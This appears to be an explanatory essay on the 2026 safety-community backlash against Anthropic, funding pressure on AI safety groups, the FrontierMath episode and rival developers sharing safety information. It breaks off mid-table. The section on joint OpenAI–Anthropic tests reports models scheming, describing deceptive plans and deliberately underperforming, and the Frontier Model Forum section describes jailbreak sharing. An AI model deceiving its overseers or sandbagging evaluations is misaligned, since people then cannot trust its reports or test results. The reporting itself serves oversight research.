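Some of the backlash against Anthropic in November 2026 came from inside the safety community. The Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on the 18th, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the sale raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion and was the largest public offering ever. Dan Hendrycks, its co-author, is the Center's executive director.

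The signers of the three-sentence Statement say Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

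A short introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but it singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as an AI safety company and using that reputation for commercial and political advantage. Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US and signed the Statement, gives a similar reason in *Anthropic delenda est*. She calls Anthropic perhaps not the most evil AI company but "the most insidious", because it has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it.

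More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories include the leaders of ControlAI, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and three Fields Medal-winning mathematicians. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the open-source AI company Hugging Face, also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc, and the chief executive of the Authors Guild. Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Hendrycks said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all saw a danger in any company that persuades itself that its dominance serves everyone. Hendrycks has also said that some groups were afraid to sign.

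The list of signers is better evidence of how widely people distrust Anthropic than of whether the accusations are true, since winning a Fields Medal doesn't give someone expertise in a company's lobbying. At least one signer, Igor Babuschkin, has a competing interest, because he co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the Statement, and the Center made three charges that can be checked against Anthropic's words and actions. According to Constantin, the charges are that Anthropic pitches recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning about it, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

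### Warning and racing

According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies routinely list dangers alongside their strengths in a prospectus, so these warnings don't settle whether Anthropic also promoted recursive self-improvement as a reason to buy its shares.

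The evidence about what Anthropic does is better. In October, Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI regulation, published a list of actions that he thought conflicted with the company's warnings. He pointed to deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing the company's own chips, and heavy spending on computing to speed up AI research. He also said that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the list and Dario Amodei's reply.

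Amodei answered that all this was ordinary business and predated his call to slow the frontier. That explains the timing but doesn't address the signers' objection to this kind of business. Jacob Coxon gave a similar description after leaving Anthropic, writing that people there know how dangerous the technology is but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think rivals would be less responsible, according to Fortune (2026).

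Amodei might object to the word "first". His race to the top requires Anthropic to be at the frontier, but a company can be there without leading. However, Calvin's list includes a comment by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei agreed that the comment was one of several things the company could have handled better. Anyone who believed it would have a reason to keep racing even when a careful rival was ahead.

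### The change to the Responsible Scaling Policy

The charge about safety pledges is the easiest to check. In its original 2023 policy, as GovAI explains, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

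For AI that could automate AI research, Anthropic's recommendations for all developers differ greatly from its plan for itself. It recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong case that the system has no dangerous goals, or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. The developer should also show that malicious insiders couldn't use the system to cause a catastrophe, and that even the chief executive couldn't easily get around the internal rules. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of Claude's behaviour and published reports with outside review. But Anthropic says it can't on its own guarantee that AI this advanced will be safe, so its promise is weakest for the technology that the Statement is about.

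Anthropic said it made the change partly because tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and because governments had acted more slowly than it hoped. One company might also be unable to provide the strongest protections. For example, researchers at RAND, a think tank, had concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this had not yet happened, so it gave up the commitment before competition had forced it to choose.

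The new version adds some accountability by requiring Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, sometimes with outside review, and to grade its own progress towards its public goals for safety. Anthropic also promises to follow its industry recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, which is the sensible policy in a trust dilemma.

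It is therefore fair to say that the promise to pause was "weakened", whatever one thinks of the additions. It wasn't done "quietly", since Anthropic explained the change in a long public post on the day it took effect, and its change log lists four further revisions by 8 July. The signers have a better complaint about how the company has used the policy since. After Coxon resigned in September, Anthropic cited the policy in defence of its safety record and claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

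### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Calvin thought its wording was meant to prevent states from blocking dangerous AI.

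Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, compared Anthropic's proposal with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He found the proposal stronger in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law.

The bill is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's public position. In June the company had urged Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Amodei had also called for a regulator that could stop the release of a dangerous model. A regulator that first has to prove an imminent catastrophe in court would struggle to do that, and the developers with the most capable models would benefit most. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state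 laws, which it called "not precise enough". Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the bill better.

Anthropic has also lobbied for stricter rules. Amodei told Calvin that the company had played a key role in passing SB 53, California's AI safety law, when AI regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. The leaked bill supports the charge that Anthropic tried to weaken regulation, but one bill doesn't establish that this was its general aim or that its motive was selfish. David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which implies the opposite, that it wants rules that are too strict. The company rejects the accusation, according to Fortune (2026).

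### What the defence answers

Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought to create a race to the top. In a more specific reply to Calvin, written before the Statement, Amodei listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that lost it money or political support, including using strict filters against biological weapons, delaying the release of its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. He also wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society", which is similar to Ngo's point about the world's defences.

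Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had been costly, but thought that other legitimate considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. The decisions are good evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for safety. But most of them would do little to limit what Anthropic could do if it became dominant, so they don't address the accusation that it is amassing power.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) offers a wider defence, answering people who think AI companies exaggerate the danger to promote their products, distract from present harms or obtain regulation that shuts out competitors. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other people have given up money to warn about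 AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

Alexander also shows that Amodei was worried about superintelligence long before he had a company to promote. In 2013, when he didn't work in technology, Amodei debated the risk at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. At OpenAI in 2017, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would win.

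This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but the Statement's argument doesn't depend on them being insincere. Hendrycks describes a company that has convinced itself, and a company that believes its own warnings has less excuse for racing. Alexander's evidence weakens the suggestion that Anthropic invented the danger to obtain favourable laws, but it is irrelevant to whether Anthropic is speeding up AI research, should have kept its promise to pause, or drafted too weak a bill. Alexander wrote a month before the Statement and the day before Politico published the bill.

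Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, accepts for the sake of argument that a company might build superintelligence because it can't stop others from doing so. Soares (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, says he is not confident whether that would be moral. But he thinks anyone who takes on this responsibility has a greater one to do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He criticises Amodei for avoiding a television interviewer's question in September about whether AI could kill everyone. Amodei's defenders can point to his calls for a coordinated slowdown, so the dispute is partly about how much effort is enough.

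### Agreement without a remedy

The signers want very different things. Soares and Elmore want to stop work on superintelligence, while Verdon's movement wants AI built as fast as possible. Invented ratings for two signers who disagree in this way, where 1 is the best outcome, show how both could still sign the same statement.

| Signer | Anthropic dominates | Many developers press ahead | Governments impose a halt |
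|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of a halt | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Accelerationist | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 |

This accelerationist and the supporter of a halt would both rather have many developers than a dominant Anthropic, so both can oppose its dominance. But the accelerationist would prefer a dominant Anthropic to a halt. The supporter of a halt gains very little if Anthropic's rivals take its place, and has to hope that damaging the company's reputation will make a halt more likely.

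The Statement avoids this problem by asking for no particular law, treaty or change at Anthropic. It would probably have lost some signers if it had proposed one. Even people who agree that the Responsible Scaling Policy is inadequate disagree about what is wrong with it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says the policy focused too much on future catastrophes from the start and neglected the harm that present systems cause, while many of the signers think it takes catastrophe too lightly.

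A coalition like this can make it harder for one company to gain public trust, but it can't easily negotiate with that company, because nobody could make a deal on behalf of all the signers. If Anthropic offered to restore its promise to pause, some signers would welcome the offer, others would call it inadequate, and the accelerationists would probably oppose it.

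## Does money from developers and their staff silence critics?

Dan Hendrycks said that some groups had been afraid to sign *The MisAnthropic Statement*. He meant safety groups that privately agreed with it but feared for their relationships or funding. If he is right, the public argument about Anthropic is a misleading guide to what safety organisations think.

Hendrycks didn't name any groups or describe any threats or withdrawn grants. He organised the Statement, so it reflects better on him if groups declined to sign out of fear rather than disagreement. He has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. No group seems to have said publicly that it wanted to sign but was afraid to, though fear would probably also stop a group from saying so.

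A group that accepts every factual charge might still not sign because it dislikes the wording or thinks it can achieve more by arguing with Anthropic in private. Even a group that fears damaging the relationship may not be worried about money. An evaluator, for example, may fear losing access to models.

### How money can silence people without a threat

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out resource dependence theory in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They defined dependence as the importance of a resource to an organisation multiplied by the extent to which a few others control it. How freely those others can allocate the resource also matters. A small nonprofit that relies on grants is dependent in all these ways because it needs the money for salaries, few donors give to its field, and any of them can decline to renew a grant without giving a reason.

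Suppose a group gets 60% of its budget from one donor, and its director guesses that signing a statement would add a 5% chance of losing that grant and having to dismiss most of the staff. One more name on a list of a thousand changes very little, so the director can sensibly stay quiet because of a slight fear that may be mistaken, and the donor may never know about it.

The same director might still publish a damaging test result that nobody else had, because speaking up would then achieve much more. So even if Hendrycks is right about the Statement, it doesn't follow that safety groups are hiding what they find.

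Career prospects put similar pressure on individuals, because a young researcher who might apply to Anthropic next year has a reason to be polite about it now, whoever pays for their current job. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reported, and people still move between developers and the organisations that study them. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving funds, reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), those alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies. The funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, added that some people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at those companies and think they would do as much good there.

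Staff also move from funders to developers. Joe Carlsmith left Coefficient Giving for Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he had shown the post to both organisations' communications teams before publishing it, but was speaking only for himself. He may have shown it to them only as a courtesy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, has also joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Grantees know about these connections and may guess how a donor feels without asking.

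Donors can also shape a field without anyone holding back an opinion. Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research rather than through applications. If a funder chooses groups that already share its outlook, those groups can speak honestly while critics who don't share it struggle to hire. Berger warned his own organisation against thinking it has all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors".

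The most direct kind of pressure is paying people to stay silent, and the known cases involve employees. In 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the online forum LessWrong, said in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* that he was confident Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. He based this on private information that he couldn't share. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and that the company was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Public criticism helped to end the practice.

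### Who pays for AI safety work

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists what the main funders gave in 2025 and what they may give in 2026. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give through each other. The list leaves out governments and developers' own safety teams.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
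|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, early investors in Anthropic |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Several large donors whom it advises |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss nonprofit that also makes for-profit investments |
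| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Others | $29 million | $50 million | Various |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the 2025 total of $554 million. Its share of the 2026 forecasts is lower, at about 56%, but that doesn't make the field much more independent of developers, since $250 million of the new money would come from a foundation whose wealth depends on OpenAI. The $1 billion forecast is also uncertain, because Coefficient Giving said in March that its AI grants might not increase dramatically in 2026, as it would prioritise longer-term growth.

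Tuna and Moskovitz have tried to reduce their conflict of interest. Their spokesperson said that in 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into an unnamed nonprofit so that they would not profit personally (Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). But that nonprofit still has more to spend when Anthropic does well.

Investing in Anthropic doesn't always make a donor protective of it. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, yet his priorities as a donor include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* records that his fund recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, 86% of it for AI work. The Center for AI Safety received more than $9 million from Coefficient Giving in 2022 and 2023 but still organised the Statement. Hendrycks's own group is therefore a counterexample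 to the simplest version of his claim, though an organisation with a well-known leader and other donors can take risks that a group of five people can't.

### Gifts that have not arrived

The sums above are small compared with what Anthropic's founders and staff may soon give away. Canelakes (2026) explained in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's share offering has so far produced mostly promises to donate.

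Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which it wholly owns. The stake was worth about $74 billion on 23 November, but the company has announced no timetable for spending it. About half of the staff take part in a donation programme in which Anthropic adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company's match would add $53 billion, at $95 a share. The seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offering price. In its filing, Anthropic calls those pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money or when.

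Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), so some may already have made gifts. Donated money could also stay for years in donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but have no deadline for passing the money on.

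Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, but 1% of the staff pledges and the company's match would be about $760 million, more than every funder in the bulletin gave in 2025. A group hoping for a share could censor itself before anyone has offered it money. Because there would be no record of this, not even a withdrawn offer, the effect of expected gifts is harder to study than that of grants.

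*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the worry that money could silence the groups meant to oversee Anthropic. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good, and "Moloch" is slang for a bad outcome that nobody intended.) The post compares this to regulatory capture, because Anthropic's staff would become the main funders of the company's watchdogs. The comparison is imperfect because the staff are thousands of people with different opinions, not one company. Some of them may want to fund tougher scrutiny of their employer, and they know better than most donors where it is needed.

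The amount that even generous and open-minded donors can give depends on Anthropic's share price. When the shares fell from about $95 to $87.64, the estimated value of the company's fund, the staff pledges and the match fell by $12 billion. A campaign that persuaded governments to ban recursive self-improvement would probably reduce the donations it later received.

Anthropic also funds advocacy directly. It has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The group would risk a great deal by campaigning against a bill that Anthropic had drafted.

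Staff who own shares also face a conflict of interest. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its stock. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that such stakes could affect how employees approach safety decisions. Amodei said on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business nor political pressure".

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

The best-documented case of developer money causing trouble involves FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The problems can take specialists hours or days, and because they were new, a model could not pass by repeating answers from the internet. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the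 benchmark.

OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems. Unlike its competitors, it had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Its agreement with Epoch had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but not all of them, and it hadn't named the company. Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they didn't know OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

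Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was only verbal.

Epoch then published an account of who owned the problems and who could see them. It also kept the solutions to about 50 of them from OpenAI so it could check the company's scores independently. In Epoch's April 2025 test, the public version of o3 scored about 10%. This doesn't prove OpenAI cheated, because the public model differed from the one tested in December and had less computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems.

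A later result is evidence against cheating. Epoch withheld from OpenAI 20 of the 48 private problems in a harder set. In January 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 10 of those 20 but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI could see. The model should have done better on the visible problems if OpenAI had trained it on them.

OpenAI's money bought exclusive access and about a month of public silence, but there is no good evidence that it bought a false score. The silence was still harmful because readers judged an extraordinary result without knowing that the company being tested owned the test, and the mathematicians couldn't make an informed choice about whether to help.

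### Evidence from medicine

Nobody has done a large study of whether funding changes the conclusions of AI safety research. Medicine has much better evidence, because companies have sponsored thousands of trials of their own products. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed this evidence for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research, in *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017). They combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies.

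| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 in 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference. The last row suggests that sponsored researchers were more likely to write conclusions that their data didn't support.

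The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks for bias and slightly better on blinding, which means hiding from participants and researchers who received which treatment. The effect may come from choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative or leaving an unfavourable result unpublished. An AI developer that pays for a study could likewise influence which dangers the researchers test for.

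These numbers can't be applied to AI safety. A drug company usually sponsors a trial of its own product, whereas most AI safety money comes from foundations, and much of the work doesn't assess any particular company's model. Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, which would raise the ratios even without bias. And the review covers what researchers published, while Hendrycks's claim concerns what organisations chose not to say. The review is a good reason to be suspicious of evaluations that a developer has paid for, but a much weaker reason to think that a grant from Coefficient Giving silences a campaign group.

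### Safeguards

Organisations can protect themselves in several ways, and each works against a different kind of dependence.

| Safeguard | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing funders | Readers' ignorance of the conflict | The dependence itself |
| Capping any one donor's share | The power of one donor to close the organisation | Donors who share an employer or own the same stock |
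| Pooled or blind funds | A donor's power to punish a particular critic | Dependence on the fund's managers and on donors staying in |
| Endowments | The need to renew grants | The first donor's choice of whom to endow |
| Refusing developers' payments | Direct financial pressure from the company | Gifts from its staff, free access to its models, and careers |

Disclosing funding takes little effort and would have prevented most of the damage in the FrontierMath case. Disclosure should cover funders' names and the conditions attached to their money, because a contract that forbids an evaluator to reveal its client matters more than the size of the fee.

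Caps are harder to apply while one funder is so large. If every group had limited Coefficient Giving to half of the group's income in 2025, Coefficient Giving could have given only $154 million of its $400 million, matching the total from other funders, unless the groups had found money elsewhere. A cap on each donor can also still leave a group dependent on one company. If ten Anthropic employees each supplied 5% of a group's budget, they would all pass a 10% limit, but half of the group's income would depend on Anthropic's shares. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. They learned this painfully in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed and the grants he had promised disappeared.

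FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, draws on a wider range of funders than most. It secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, with main supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Fund, a pooled fund supported by the developers' Frontier Model Forum (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)). Pooling makes it harder for one developer to cut off a researcher who embarrasses it. But developers could share a dislike of some kinds of research, so a pool protects critics of one company better than critics of the whole industry. Hiding the source of the money adds less protection than it seems to when everybody can guess the source.

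An endowment gives the most freedom, but few groups will ever have one. At a cautious spending rate of 4% a year, an organisation needs $250 million to spend $10 million annually. The Future of Life Institute came close to this in 2021, when the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens worth about $665 million. Its chair, Max Tegmark, signed the Statement, but he was already a vocal critic of AI companies, so the money may only have let him continue. Anthropic could create similar independence by giving some of its fund's shares outright to an outside body, which would sell them and choose the recipients. While the company owns the fund, it has the final say over who benefits. It has promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

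METR refuses payment from developers for its evaluations, but has accepted free use of their models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the incentive to please a paying client. Neither this policy nor any of the other safeguards relieves the pressure on METR researchers not to criticise a developer they hope to work for later. Developers could reduce that pressure by hiring people who have publicly criticised them.

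## Can competing developers share safety information?

A developer that discovers how criminals got past its safeguards can warn its competitors without waiting for a grant or a new law. Six companies have agreed to exchange such warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Sharing safety research is harder, because the research can improve a product and because competitors who work closely together may break competition law.

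### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that it had six members: the four founders, Amazon and Meta (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). They did not include Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer. A criminal who loses access to a member's model can try a non-member's model instead, and that developer may never receive the Forum's warnings.

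In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks to national security and public safety. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data |
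| Threats | Who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help make weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act on its own |

Information about capabilities is harder to share. If a company finds that its unreleased model can help someone make a virus, its competitors need to know before they release something similar, but the warning also reveals how far the company has got. In the 2013 race model, teams take fewer precautions when they learn they are nearly level with each other.

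The Forum spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the agreement's scope and legal protections. It also tested some early briefings. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Members now exchange information confidentially through a system meant to protect their intellectual property and keep them within antitrust (competition) law.

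In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts about biology or hacking that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. It planned to try sharing with frontier developers outside the Forum.

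This is encouraging, but the only evidence for it comes from the Forum and its members. The full agreement is unpublished, and Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works. Outsiders don't know how many warnings members have sent, how long they waited before sending them, or whether a warning has ever led a company to change or delay a model. They also don't know whether a member faces any consequences for keeping quiet about a serious flaw.

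The Forum has good reason not to publish a list of working jailbreaks. It could still publish the number of warnings in each category and the typical delay between finding a flaw and reporting it, which would help outsiders judge the system without helping attackers.

### Sharing information about copied models

In 2026 Forum members began using it against competitors who copy their models through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". This is often much cheaper than building an equally good model from scratch. Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation that broke their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part and pointed to a memo in which it had told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek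 was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

Meserole told Congress that a student model can acquire its teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and that if the student's developer releases it openly, anyone can use those abilities for an attack. He thought efforts to protect American infrastructure would fail unless the government also dealt with this kind of copying.

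The companies also have a lot of money at stake. A person familiar with US officials' estimates told Bloomberg that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai linked the companies' complaints to arguments for restricting exports of AI chips to China.

So the sharing probably serves both safety and market position. According to Bloomberg, the companies let outside developers use distillation to build products that don't compete with their own, which suggests that market position matters a great deal. A rule aimed purely at safety would depend on which abilities someone was copying, and would treat a harmless competitor more leniently than a dangerous customer.

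This is also an easy kind of cooperation for the companies. In the earlier worked example, B hesitated to share its technique because sharing would help A win. Sharing evidence about a copier holds back a third company and leaves A and B roughly where they were. The distillation work is therefore good evidence that the Forum's system can carry useful information between rivals, but weak evidence that members would use it when sharing would put them at a disadvantage.

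### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models, and they published the results at the same time in August. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, the companies tested for flattery of users, attempts at self-preservation, whistleblowing, willingness to help with misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests and human oversight.

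Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that none of the models tested seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while the company's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to cooperate with misuse, and testers obtained detailed instructions for making drugs.

VentureBeat reported that both companies found reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, more resistant to jailbreaks than ordinary chat models. It counted o4-mini among the resistant models. This can be consistent with o4-mini's poor result on misuse, because a model may resist elaborate tricks but still comply with some straightforward harmful requests.

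Some of the tests looked for scheming, in which a model deceives people to pursue a goal of its own. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, reasoning models had both the highest and the lowest rates of scheming, and the average across all the models was below 25%. Some models described their deceptive plans in their reasoning, and others deliberately did badly on a task. The testers designed extreme situations to put the models under pressure, so these rates are weak evidence of how often the models would deceive an ordinary user.

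The exercise had some advantages over a company testing itself. A competitor brings different tests and has no reason to hide a flaw. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, it reported o3's strengths as well as the other models' weaknesses, so it wasn't just looking for ways to embarrass OpenAI. Still, companies that test each other can retaliate for a harsh report, and they might come to soften their reports as a result.

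The main limitation was that both companies tested models the public could already use. Finding a serious flaw could have influenced the next model, but it would have been too late to prevent the release of the one tested. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the companies may have avoided unreleased models for fear of attracting regulators' attention, though commercial secrecy would also be enough to explain the choice.

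The two companies don't appear to have published a second round, although both have since released far more capable models. However, in September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*).

### What antitrust law forbids

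Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between companies, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements as illegal *per se*, which means the companies can't defend themselves by pointing to good effects. Fixing prices, dividing up customers and restricting output usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

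Felstead's 2025 paper gives examples of how a well-meant safety agreement could break competition law. Two developers might agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that both could afford more safety research. A court could treat this as price fixing, whatever the money was for. They might also agree that one would serve businesses and the other consumers, to avoid duplicating work, but this would divide the market.

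Testing each other's models or exchanging incident reports is much less risky, and Felstead thinks courts would probably uphold most such arrangements. But useful safety information can come with commercial information. Someone who tests an unreleased model may be able to guess when it will go on sale and how good it will be. Competitors who know each other's release dates and prices can compete less fiercely without agreeing to. An agreement to pause development raises a harder legal problem, since it restricts output.

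A company can't settle the matter by persuading one official, because the Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general, private businesses and individuals can all bring antitrust cases. A private plaintiff who wins can normally collect three times the damage they suffered.

Even a small chance of losing a lawsuit can stop a company from sharing. Suppose an exchange of test results is worth $20 million to a developer, and its lawyers see a 3% chance of losing a case over $300 million of damage. With damages tripled, it could owe $900 million, so the expected cost is $27 million and the developer should decline. If it had to pay only for the actual damage, the expected cost would be $9 million and it should go ahead. These figures are invented, and they leave out legal fees, bad publicity, and the benefit to everyone else of safer AI, which the developer has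 little financial reason to count.

Anthropic told a US government agency in 2024 that clarity on antitrust would help determine whether and how AI companies could work together on safety standards. Meserole asked Congress for guidance on which security information companies can share under antitrust and export control law. Their concern is reasonable, but a company that doesn't want to share could also use it as an excuse. The Forum's members found a legal way to exchange jailbreaks, so antitrust law can't be the only reason they keep other safety information private.

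### Changing the rules

Felstead discusses several ways to reduce the legal risk.

| Remedy | What it would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
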